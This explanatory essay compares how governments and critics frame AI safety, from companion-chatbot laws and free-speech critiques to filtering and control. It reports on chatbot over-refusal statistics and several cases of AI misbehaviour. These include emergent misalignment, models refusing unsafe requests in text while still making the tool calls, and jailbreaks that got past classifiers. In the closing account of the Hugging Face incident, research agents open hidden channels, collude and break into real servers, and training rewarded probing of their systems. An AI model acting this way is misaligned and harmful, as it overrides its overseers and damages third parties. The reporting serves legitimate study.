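The EU regulates slurs outside its chapter on AI safety. The practical advantage is that the people who assess biological weapons don't have to decide what counts as hate speech. But some harms may not be covered by any law. For example, a private conversation with a chatbot is not a post on a platform, and it is usually too small to be a systemic risk.

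### Companion chatbots and online safety

Private conversations matter most with companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Several governments have written rules specifically for these chatbots, often after reports of suicides like Adam Raine's.

California addresses catastrophic risk and harmful chatbot conversations in separate laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed two weeks apart in the autumn of 2025. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they deal with catastrophic risk, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons, cyberattacks or a model evading control. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users to crisis services. If operators know that a user is a child, they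 must remind the child every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm. He said the bill might amount to a total ban for minors. Supporters thought children should not have these products until companies could make them safe. As with content filters, the disagreement is partly about the downsides of refusing a user, though here the law, rather than the chatbot, would refuse the child.

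New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users that the companion isn't human. The federal government has no comparable law, but in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test the effects of companion chatbots on children.

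China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable custom human-like agents as the date approached. The draft from December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. It prohibited emotional manipulation and encouragement of suicide, along with the political content that Chinese rules usually prohibit. It also barred providers from designing products to replace human contact or make users addicted. The draft required providers to remind users to pause after two hours of use, and to have a person take over if a user said they intended to kill themselves.

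Much of this resembles California's approach. The two governments have similar ideas about how chatbots should treat lonely teenagers, though they disagree about what chatbots may say about politics.

Britain regulates chatbots mainly through its Online Safety Act of 2023, which Parliament wrote for social media and search engines. In November 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, explained in an open letter that the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with one another, if it searches several websites, or if it can produce pornography. The letter followed reports that users had created chatbots imitating Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British teenagers who had died.

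That leaves out a chatbot that only talks privately to one person and does none of these things. The gap exists because lawmakers were thinking of what users post to other users. In February 2026 the government announced that it would close the gap by requiring every chatbot provider to comply with the duties on illegal content. This would still not cover everything harmful a chatbot might say, because some cruel or misleading advice is legal.

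### A shared list of risks

The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. The 2026 edition sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and manipulation. The only systemic risks it lists are effects on jobs and human autonomy.

The first edition, in January 2025, listed more risks. It classed bias as a malfunction, alongside unreliability and loss of control, and its systemic risks included privacy, copyright, the environment and the concentration of the market in a few companies. Bias and these systemic risks don't have their own headings in the 2026 edition, in which the experts chose to concentrate on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities.

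Limiting the report to new harms is a reasonable way to keep it to a manageable length, but it also means that a well-known harm can be dropped because it isn't new. The change is similar to Britain's, though the report kept jobs and overreliance on chatbots, which a security institute might easily have left out. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, even with its narrower list.

### The test cases

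The table shows where each government puts the seven cases. For the United States it gives the federal position.

| Case | Britain | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving system crashes | Vehicle law | Vehicle regulator | Vehicle rules | Vehicle law |
| Chatbot helps with a pathogen | AI Security Institute | CAISSI and the accord | AI safety guidance | Code's safety chapter |
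| Agent breaks into another firm | AI Security Institute | The accord | AI safety guidance | Code's safety chapter |
| Thieves copy weights | AI Security Institute | CAISSI, as security | AI safety guidance | Code's safety chapter |
| Chatbot writes a slur | Online Safety Act, if illegal and in scope | Generally lawful | Forbidden content | Platform and hate speech law |
| Chatbot encourages suicide | Online Safety Act, if in scope | Federal inquiry, state laws | Chatbot rules | AI Act, if manipulative, and liability law |
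| Hiring model marks down women | Equality law | Employment law | Discrimination rules | AI Act, as high-risk |

All four governments treat the pathogen as a problem for AI safety or security. They agree almost as much about the agent's break-in and the stolen weights, although existing laws against hacking and theft also apply to them. Specialists at each government's institute are most likely to work on these three cases, whatever the institute is called.

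None of these governments makes its AI institute responsible for car crashes, because each already had people who deal with cars. The Associated Press contrasts the voluntary testing of AI models with the work of the American vehicle regulator, which crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets standards.

The governments differ most about the slur. China treats it as a security risk even if only one person reads it. In the United States, the constitution protects most offensive speech, and federal officials would probably describe a rule against it as censorship. Britain and the EU consider whether the words are illegal and where they appeared, so the same slur might break the law on a social network but not in a private chat.

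Governments everywhere treat chatbot harm to suicidal teenagers as a safety problem, but usually under the heading of online safety, child protection or liability. From December 2026, a new EU directive treats software as a product and counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage. This settles, for Europe, part of the dispute between the Raine family and OpenAI in California, though a European family would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and caused the harm.

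The hiring model falls outside the British institute's work because of the renaming, and the American accord doesn't cover it either. Ordinary discrimination law still applies in both countries, but a 2025 presidential order told US federal agencies to give low priority to cases where a practice has unequal effects without intent to discriminate. A model trained on past decisions may have such effects. China's rules for generative AI prohibit discrimination by sex, but they apply only to services for the public, so they would not cover a hiring model that a company uses only internally. The EU treats hiring systems as high-risk because of their effect on people's rights. It has postponed the resulting duties until December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

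## The view that AI safety is censorship

Howard Lutnick complained about censorship when he renamed the American AI safety institute, and many people outside government think much of what companies call AI safety is censorship. Some of them are free-speech campaigners, who object when a company decides in advance which lawful things a chatbot may say. Others, mostly on the political right, think the people who moderated social media have moved into AI and brought their politics with them. The two groups often complain about the same refusals, but a free-speech campaigner would defend a chatbot that insults President Trump as readily as one that insults his opponents.

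### Blocking speech before anyone writes it

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) is an American organisation that defends free speech. In FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, Jacob Mchangama, who runs the think tank The Future of Free Speech, contrasts two ways of dealing with harmful uses of AI. Under "User Empowerment", a chatbot is considered a tool, and the law punishes people who use it for fraud or harassment. Under "Preemptive Safetyism", some speech is considered harmful in itself, so companies or governments stop chatbots from producing it.

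American courts have long been suspicious of orders that stop people from publishing, and the reasons apply fairly well to chatbots. After publication, a judge can read the words and look for the harm they did, and the speaker can appeal. If a chatbot refuses to write a pamphlet, nobody can check whether the pamphlet would have hurt anyone. The refusal also affects everyone who asks, including historians and novelists, while a prosecution affects only the person who misused the result.

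The comparison with censorship is imperfect, since someone whose chatbot won't write a pamphlet can still write it themselves. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024) accepts that companies also have freedom of expression and have no legal duty to produce offensive text. But all six free chatbots it reviewed had policies restricting speech, so a few companies were setting the limits for almost everyone.

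Those policies were also vague. Only one of the six companies, Cohere, defined misinformation, and its definition mentioned false claims about government policies and public figures. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama feared that a company could use such a rule to enforce an official version of events. Vague rules also make it easier for officials to pressure a company in private, because the company has no clear policy to cite. Mchangama mentions one case of government pressure, in which Google restricted what its chatbot Gemini could say about India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, for much of 2024 after the Indian government accused the company of breaking the law.

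Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama also think a chatbot needs fewer rules about hateful language than a social network does. One test in the United Nations' guidance on incitement to hatred is how widely the words will spread. A post may reach millions of people who didn't ask for it, while a chatbot's reply normally reaches only the person who asked. Yet the chatbots' policies were broader than the social networks'. Their argument is good for a single reply, but weaker when someone asks for a thousand slightly different abusive posts, because the social network then has to find them all.

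Most people don't seem to share these objections. The Future of Free Speech surveyed people in 33 countries, and fewer than half in each country supported letting AI generate things like insults to the national flag. Mchangama answers that democracies have to protect free speech even when majorities would restrict it. He also points out that people distrust those who would impose the restrictions. In a FIRE poll in May 2025, 69 per cent of respondents were at least moderately worried that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials.

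Punishing misuse afterwards works for fraud and harassment, where a victim can complain and a court can award damages, but it doesn't work for a pandemic. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama accept this, writing that nobody wants chatbots to help people create biohazards or malware, and that chatbots must not produce bomb-making manuals. But information about explosives and diseases is often lawful to publish, so these exceptions have to depend on how likely and how bad the harm is, not only on what the law forbids. To judge such restrictions, they borrow a test from human rights law, under which a restriction must be clear, serve a legitimate aim and be no wider than necessary. A safety engineer could accept that test too, and would then argue about particular rules.

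### What chatbots refused to write

In January 2024, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama gave the same 28 requests to the six chatbots. Ten requests were for the arguments people make for a disputed opinion, and 18 were for a Facebook post taking one side. The subjects included abortion, transgender women in women's sport and the theory that covid escaped from a Chinese laboratory. The researchers left Cohere's chatbot out of the results, as it often argued for the opposite side to the one requested. The table gives the share of requests that the other five fulfilled.

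| Chatbot | Arguments | Facebook posts | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs' chat | 100% | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT | 100% | 56% | 71% |
| Gemini | 70% | 33% | 46% |
| Pi | 100% | 17% | 46% |
| Claude | 100% | 0% | 36% |
| Average | 94% | 39% | 59% |

Mchangama's later essay gives the number of prompts as 268. Keary, a technology journalist, gives it as 140, which is 28 requests to each of five chatbots. The 268 may be a misprint for 168, the total for all six chatbots.

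Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama found that chatbots would often write for one side of an argument but not the other, and suggested that the chatbots might be biased. Claude refused all 18 requests for posts, so those refusals can't have been one-sided. The results are better evidence of excessive caution than of bias. Four of the five chatbots explained every argument the researchers asked about, and most refusals were of requests for ready-made posts. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama acknowledge that a company might refuse those to avoid making social media more divisive. They call their evidence anecdotal because they made few requests, each only once.

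Refusals have since become less common. When The Future of Free Speech repeated its test in 2025, chatbots refused about a quarter of the requests. Its October 2025 report, *That Violates My Policies*, covers models from eight companies and describes outright refusals as rare. xAI's Grok 4 got a perfect score, and a model from the Chinese company Alibaba came last. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discussed a wider range of views than they had a year earlier. People who dislike one company's limits can therefore choose another, which weakens the claim that a few companies set the limits for everyone. But many people use whichever chatbot their employer or phone provides.

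A chatbot can also accept a request and then write something else. For the same project, Greene and Shapiro (2025), in *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, turned news headlines into questions of opinion. They told the models to answer both yes and no, and to write social media posts using the arguments for each answer. No model refused. But when asked for a post arguing for "no", the models from OpenAI and DeepSeek each argued for "yes" 22 per cent of the time. When asked to argue for "yes", OpenAI's model argued for "no" 11 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's did so 13 per cent of the time. OpenAI's model tended to avoid arguing against free speech, and DeepSeek's avoided claiming that China was destabilising the Middle East.

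Some of these switches may be mistakes. Both models switched to "yes" much more often than to "no", and "yes" presumably isn't always the same political party's answer, so the models may be worse at arguing against a proposition. But that wouldn't explain the differences between subjects. Another AI model sorted the posts, and it may have misread some of them.

A different bias appears in the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*. The board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, tested ten models in 2026, asking for writing such as protest flyers and poems critical of governments. The models refused 14 per cent of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34 per cent of requests about countries that restrict it. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned Thailand's laws on insulting the king when it refused to criticise him, although the researchers were connecting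 from Australia, where those laws don't apply. Some models said they had a rule against criticising named leaders, but then wrote flyers against Trump or King Charles.

The board used few prompts and couldn't tell whether the cause was training text, safety training or deliberate restrictions. Its results support the campaigners' worry about political speech. They give little support to the idea that chatbots mainly protect the left, since one of the leaders models refused to criticise was Saudi Arabia's crown prince.

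### The people who moderated social media

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the partisan argument in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He compared the dispute about AI with the one about trust and safety on social media. Once a company accepts some restrictions, he argued, activists and officials keep demanding more, and a small, like-minded part of American society ends up setting the rules for everyone. He thought the stakes were higher with AI because so much else would depend on it. David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's adviser on AI, said in 2025 that he worried less about *The Terminator* than about *1984*, meaning AI that lies to people and rewrites history for those in power.

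The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against internet censorship, applies the argument to particular people in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). Its main example is the researcher Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 suggested alternatives to either banning Trump from Facebook or fully restoring his account, such as delaying his posts for a week. In 2023 he joined a committee advising OpenAI on how to involve the public in setting rules for AI. The foundation also opposes placing outside evaluators such as METR inside AI companies, because it sees them as partisan overseers who claim to be neutral.

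The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* is harsher, arguing that content moderation must be the real purpose of AI safety because anyone can see the moderation, while nobody can measure the supposed protections against superintelligence. It also says that predictions of extinction help the moderators, because controlling what AI says sounds mild compared with banning AI.

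Somebody has to decide what counts as hateful or misleading, and the staff of a few companies around San Francisco are likely to have similar politics. They may sincerely think their opinions are neutral, so the argument doesn't require a conspiracy. A small political slant could matter more in a chatbot than in a newspaper, because people consult the chatbot in private and don't see what it tells others. Calling the rules "safety" also makes anyone who objects sound reckless.

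The critics are right that OpenAI took staff and methods from social media. But someone's previous job is weak evidence of what they do now. METR's best-known work measures how long a task AI agents can complete, which is unrelated to what a chatbot may say about elections. The Dossier's inference also fails, because work on a danger can be sincere even if nobody can measure its success. Paul Christiano, who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, warned companies against making their chatbots inoffensive.

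### Musk's argument about lying

Elon Musk thinks a model is unsafe if its makers train it to avoid true statements. In a 2024 talk quoted in Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, he said AI "should not be taught to lie", even when the truth is politically incorrect. He has often used the example of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which ends up killing the astronauts after its makers order it to hide the purpose of the mission from them.

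If a company rewards a model for false but polite answers about one subject, the model may learn to give convenient answers about other subjects too. This would be dangerous in a very capable system, because people would have to rely partly on what it told them about its own plans. A model might also take a rule about manners to an absurd extreme, such as putting politeness above the lives of millions. Musk's "Caitlyn Jenner test", which The Dossier recommends, checks for this by asking a chatbot whether it would misgender Jenner, a transgender celebrity, if that were the only way to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

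People who worry about catastrophe should take the point about honesty seriously, and many do. But it is an argument only against training models to state or imply falsehoods. A chatbot that says it won't explain how to grow a pathogen isn't lying. Google's image generator did something worse in February 2024, when it misrepresented history by drawing America's founding fathers as black. The Jenner test is less persuasive, since a chatbot's silly answer to a far-fetched question is weak evidence of how an agent would behave with access to real missiles.

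A company that promises the truth still has to decide what is true, and Musk's own company has had trouble following his principle. Greene and Shapiro cite reports that Grok ignored sources critical of Musk and Trump, and that after a change to its instructions it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa without prompting.

### Political slant

A chatbot that answers every question can still slant its answers. In a May 2025 Stanford working paper that Greene and Shapiro cite, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied how slanted chatbots' answers seem to users. About 10,000 Americans judged answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant.

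Democrats and Republicans agreed, which makes this good evidence of how the answers come across. But if one party is wrong about a fact, an accurate answer will seem to favour the other, so a perceived slant is not necessarily a mistake. The study also gives little reason to blame safety staff. Grok 3 leaned left too, although Musk had promised an "anti-woke" chatbot, so the cause may be the text that all these models learn from.

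AI companies have responded to such criticism. In February 2025 OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec to endorse "intellectual freedom", so that ChatGPT would discuss controversial subjects instead of avoiding them. In October it reported that GPT-5 showed about 30 per cent less political bias than earlier models in a test of roughly 500 questions. The next month Anthropic published a test that compares how a model handles matching requests from the left and the right. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96 and GPT-5 scored 89. Each company designed its own test, and Anthropic used Claude as the grader, so these scores need outside confirmation. Still, the companies loosened their limits on political speech while they continued to work on weapons and loss of control, which is hard to explain if the purpose of AI safety was censorship.

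### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Truth-seeking means being truthful and giving priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), a summary in a database of AI laws, explains that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

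The order is milder than its title suggests. It applies only to what the government buys, so a company may still sell a different chatbot to everyone else. A government that pays for a research tool can reasonably insist on accurate history.

But neutrality is harder to require than accuracy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, the order published in the Federal Register, opens by calling diversity, equity and inclusion one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies, and it doesn't single out any right-wing ideology. An official judging whether an answer about racism is neutral therefore knows which kind of bias the president wants to find. Because companies prefer to build one model for all their customers, a rule about federal purchases may also change the answers other people get from chatbots.

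Some officials have gone further than setting terms for purchases. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded explanations from four technology companies because their chatbots had supposedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* cites two legal experts who said the companies had a strong legal position. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not use their power over private companies to punish speech they dislike.

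### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). They later disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

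On 27 February 2026, after the talks failed, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk and said soldiers would never be hostage to "the ideological whims of Big Tech". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

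Hegseth's complaint goes well beyond the usual criticism of AI safety as censorship. Anthropic wanted to restrict what the military did with Claude, and neither of its two conditions concerned offensive speech. One was against mass surveillance, which anyone who cares about free speech has good reason to dislike.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August. She wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

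On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the evidence the majority relied on. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this fear reasonable. It also thought the law didn't require bad intentions on Anthropic's part, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

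The judges also disagreed about the government's motive. The California court saw retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. The majority in Washington found that the decision came from the company's refusal of a contract term and had no connection to its advocacy for AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports, but meanwhile contractors who used Claude for government work faced legal risks.

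### Whether the state became the censor

Critics of the administration say it now does what it accused the AI companies of doing. In Homeland Security Newswire's *From Oversight to Coercion*, a philosopher who studies democracy argues that authoritarian governments often control technology without direct censorship, by discrediting the protections they dislike, which companies then drop. The philosopher thinks Trump's order did this by calling basic ethical protections "woke", and that the dispute with Anthropic showed other companies what could happen to them if they resisted. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI made a deal to supply the Pentagon.

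The administration countered by accusing Anthropic of trying to dictate military policy, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Voters can't remove the head of an AI company the way they can remove a president whose army behaves badly. Supporters of the order on "woke AI" could similarly argue that a customer who says what he wants to buy isn't censoring the seller.

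This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which it was always free to do. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* notes that even Lin's earlier, temporary ruling left it that choice. But that reason is weak grounds for barring contractors from all business with Anthropic, including non-military business. It doesn't help Missouri's attorney general either, since he was not speaking as a customer.

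The free-speech campaigners can criticise both sides without contradicting themselves. FIRE argues that free expression shouldn't depend on which party is in power, and that the Constitution should protect what chatbots say because otherwise officials could dictate it. Partisan critics find it harder to be consistent, because if the danger is AI that serves the people in power, as Sacks said, they should also worry about an administration they support.

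A drawback of FIRE's position is that the legal protection it argues for could help a company defend itself against the parents of a dead child. FIRE made this argument in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, and OpenAI already uses a free-speech argument in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

### The test cases

Most people who hold this view still accept much of AI safety. The car crash, the agent's break-in and the stolen weights don't involve opinions that anyone wants to protect, so a critic of censorship can treat all three as safety problems.

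Free-speech campaigners also accept that a chatbot shouldn't help a novice make a pathogen. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024) write that child exploitation material and "even existential risks" need firm action. In a later article, The Dossier says it is appropriate to prevent fraud, prosecute abuse and protect people from unlawful discrimination, but that activists use these aims as a pretext.

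This view differs most from the others on slurs. A free-speech campaigner would let a chatbot write a slur if someone asked for one, say for a character in a novel. But fixing a chatbot that insults someone who asked about the weather takes nothing away from anybody. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama's case for looser rules depends on chatbots working well enough that only people who request such content receive it.

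The case of the suicidal teenager is harder for them. Their test would allow a clear, narrow rule against encouraging suicide, because such a rule protects life, but it would not allow a chatbot to refuse all discussion of suicide, which would also shut out a grieving friend or a student reading *Hamlet*.

The hiring model underrates women, so correcting it would make it more accurate, and even the order against "woke AI" calls for accuracy. Some critics might still object to the correction because they suspect every fairness measure of being political.

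## Whether filtering outputs also makes AI systems reliable and controllable

The argument about censorship is mostly about the downsides of filters. Whether filters are worth using depends partly on whether they do more than keep a chatbot polite.

People who favour a broad meaning of AI safety tend to think that filtering outputs also helps make AI systems reliable and controllable. A model that writes hate speech, helps with a bomb or breaks into a computer is usually doing something its makers tried to prevent, so similar training, tests and filters should help with all three. People who use the term only for catastrophic risks often think a company could filter every rude word and leave the most serious risks unaddressed, because a system that takes control of something does so through its actions rather than its words.

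Both claims fail to distinguish refusal training, which changes the model, from content filters, which don't. Evidence about one may not apply to the other.

### A common cause in the training text

The simplest argument for treating these harms together is that hate speech and bomb instructions both come from the training text, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out. A developer who removed that material before training would have less to filter from the outputs.

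In practice, the developer still has to look for each kind of harmful content separately. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a paper on making models safe from the first stage of training, has separate keyword lists for hate and for the abuse of programming tools. The first includes "ethnic insult" and the second "buffer overflow", a common software flaw that attackers exploit, so someone who searches only for insults won't find instructions for attacking a server.

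The argument also explains a model's abilities better than its tendencies. An agent that breaks into a computer uses knowledge from its training text, but that knowledge alone doesn't explain why it broke in, just as knowing how to pick a lock doesn't explain why someone commits burglary.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow task can change its broader tendencies. In 2025, Betley and colleagues took chatbots that companies had already trained to behave well and trained them further to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The models learned to do this, as expected, but they also began giving hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was most pronounced in OpenAI's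 GPT-4o and a coding model from the Qwen family.

Models trained on secure code didn't become hostile, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as educational, so the flaws alone don't explain the change. A plausible explanation is that the models picked up what the code implied about its author. A teacher who shows flawed code to a class is being helpful, but a programmer who slips the same code to an unsuspecting customer is careless or malicious.

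Later work supports this explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked inside models for "features", patterns of internal activity that go with a recognisable theme. Strengthening one feature, which the paper calls a "toxic persona", made a model more misaligned, and suppressing it made the model less so. The same kind of misalignment appeared after training on wrong answers in many other subjects, and even in models that had never had safety training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted a similar structure from models before anyone had trained them to misbehave. The bad training seems to bring out a character that the model had already learned to imitate.

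*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that bad training also strengthened features for manipulation, mockery and getting round a model's restrictions, and weakened features for refusal, empathetic language and responding to someone in crisis. So a model trained to write bad code may also become worse at talking to a suicidal teenager. This is a rough picture, because most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with alignment and the researchers sorted them by hand.

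This is good evidence that developers can't train one kind of behaviour and assume the others will stay the same. It is weaker evidence that training a chatbot to be polite will make it a trustworthy agent, because the experiments mostly showed bad behaviour leading to more bad behaviour. The "toxic persona" study offers a little evidence that good behaviour can also spread, since a small amount of harmless training data, even on unrelated subjects, could reverse the misalignment. But researchers had recently made those models misaligned by training them on a narrow set of examples.

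A content filter would hide the hostile answers without changing the model's tendency to produce them. Because those answers revealed the problem, hiding them could even delay its discovery, unless the company watched for a sudden rise in blocked replies.

### Refusing in words and refusing in actions

If refusal training improved a model's behavior in general, a model that refuses a request in conversation should also refuse to act on it. Several research groups tested this in 2026 by giving models tools, such as functions that send a message or change a record.

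*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested models on 2,304 prompts and found that they would refuse an unsafe request in writing but still make the tool call. In the worst cases, models made the unsafe call for 66 per cent of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the five models studied, the internal signal that accompanies a refusal in chat was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models.

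Merely having tools available seems to make models refuse fewer harmful requests. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this effect, and a further drop in refusals when models had to use the tools. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports the same problem in models that work with images. One reason is that the original request gets buried under the tools' results. Showing the model the request again before its final answer helped somewhat.

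Refusal training carries over to actions in some cases. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models to refuse in text, without showing them any tool calls, and then measured how often they used a tool for a harmful request. The rate fell by about 20 percentage points in one model, 55 in another and 62 in a third. Other runs were inconclusive, and the study trained each model only once. The paper concludes that a developer can't rely on text training to control tool use.

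In all these tests a person asks for something harmful, so they are about misuse. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, also looked at autonomy risk. They compared how models ranked on three tests:

- AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes when a user asks for it
- a test of how well models resist jailbreaks
- a set of fictional scenarios in which an agent has the chance to blackmail someone or leak information, though nobody asks it to

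After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, but only 0.13 between AgentHarm and the blackmail scenarios. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both tests, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated. A model that refuses to help criminals in one test tends to refuse in another, but its refusals are a poor guide to whether it will blackmail anybody.

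This is the most direct evidence that refusing misuse and staying within one's authority are different things, but it is thin. The study covered 19 models, all from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. By one of their calculations, the difference between the two correlations might be zero. AgentHarm also counts a failed crime as safe behaviour. The model with the best AgentHarm score, Llama-3.1-8B, was one of the least capable in the study, so it may have scored well because it failed at the tasks rather than because it refused them.

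*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) gives a practical reason to distinguish between kinds of safety test. It mentions a Kiswahili resource for testing how agents behave. Someone who came across this resource might conclude that Kiswahili "safety" was covered, even though the resource doesn't address hate speech or jailbreaks in that language.

### A filter against weapons

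Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best example of a moderation method used to prevent a very large harm. The "constitution" is a list of rules, in ordinary language, about what text is allowed. A language model uses the rules to write many examples of allowed and forbidden text, and Anthropic trains filters on these examples. One filter checks what the user types, and another checks the reply as the chatbot writes it.

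*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's automated test, jailbreaks succeeded 86 per cent of the time against the unprotected model and 4.4 per cent of the time with the filters. The filters also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

Anthropic then invited the public to try to break the system. Four people passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on every question. So the filter was a serious obstacle to misuse, but a determined group could still get past it.

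The company has since reduced these drawbacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a version in which a check that uses very little computing power monitors the chatbot's internal activity in every conversation, and a larger filter handles the suspicious ones. This version refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic, or one request in 2,000. Testers found no universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

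People who think one set of methods serves every kind of harm can fairly cite this system. Platforms have used classifiers for years, and Anthropic could write a constitution about insults as easily as one about nerve gas. When the researchers moved to a new set of chemistry rules, they kept the method and trained new filters. But a filter for one kind of harm doesn't protect against another, so a company with an excellent filter for insults still has to build, test and pay for a separate filter for weapons.

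### The break-in at Hugging Face

The strongest case on the other side is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in an isolated virtual computer and had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

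OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But judging by their messages and reasoning, they assumed that an automatic scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flags honestly, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

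The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. These actions caused the damage, and a filter for hateful or sexual language is not designed to stop them. A filter on a public chatbot could not have helped either, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

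Training had left some restraint in the agents. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm a real company's systems, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Others declined to take part, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical". OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to its training methods. During one training run, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them, and the training rewarded some of this. The company is now rewarding agents for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely, a change in training that has little to do with content moderation.

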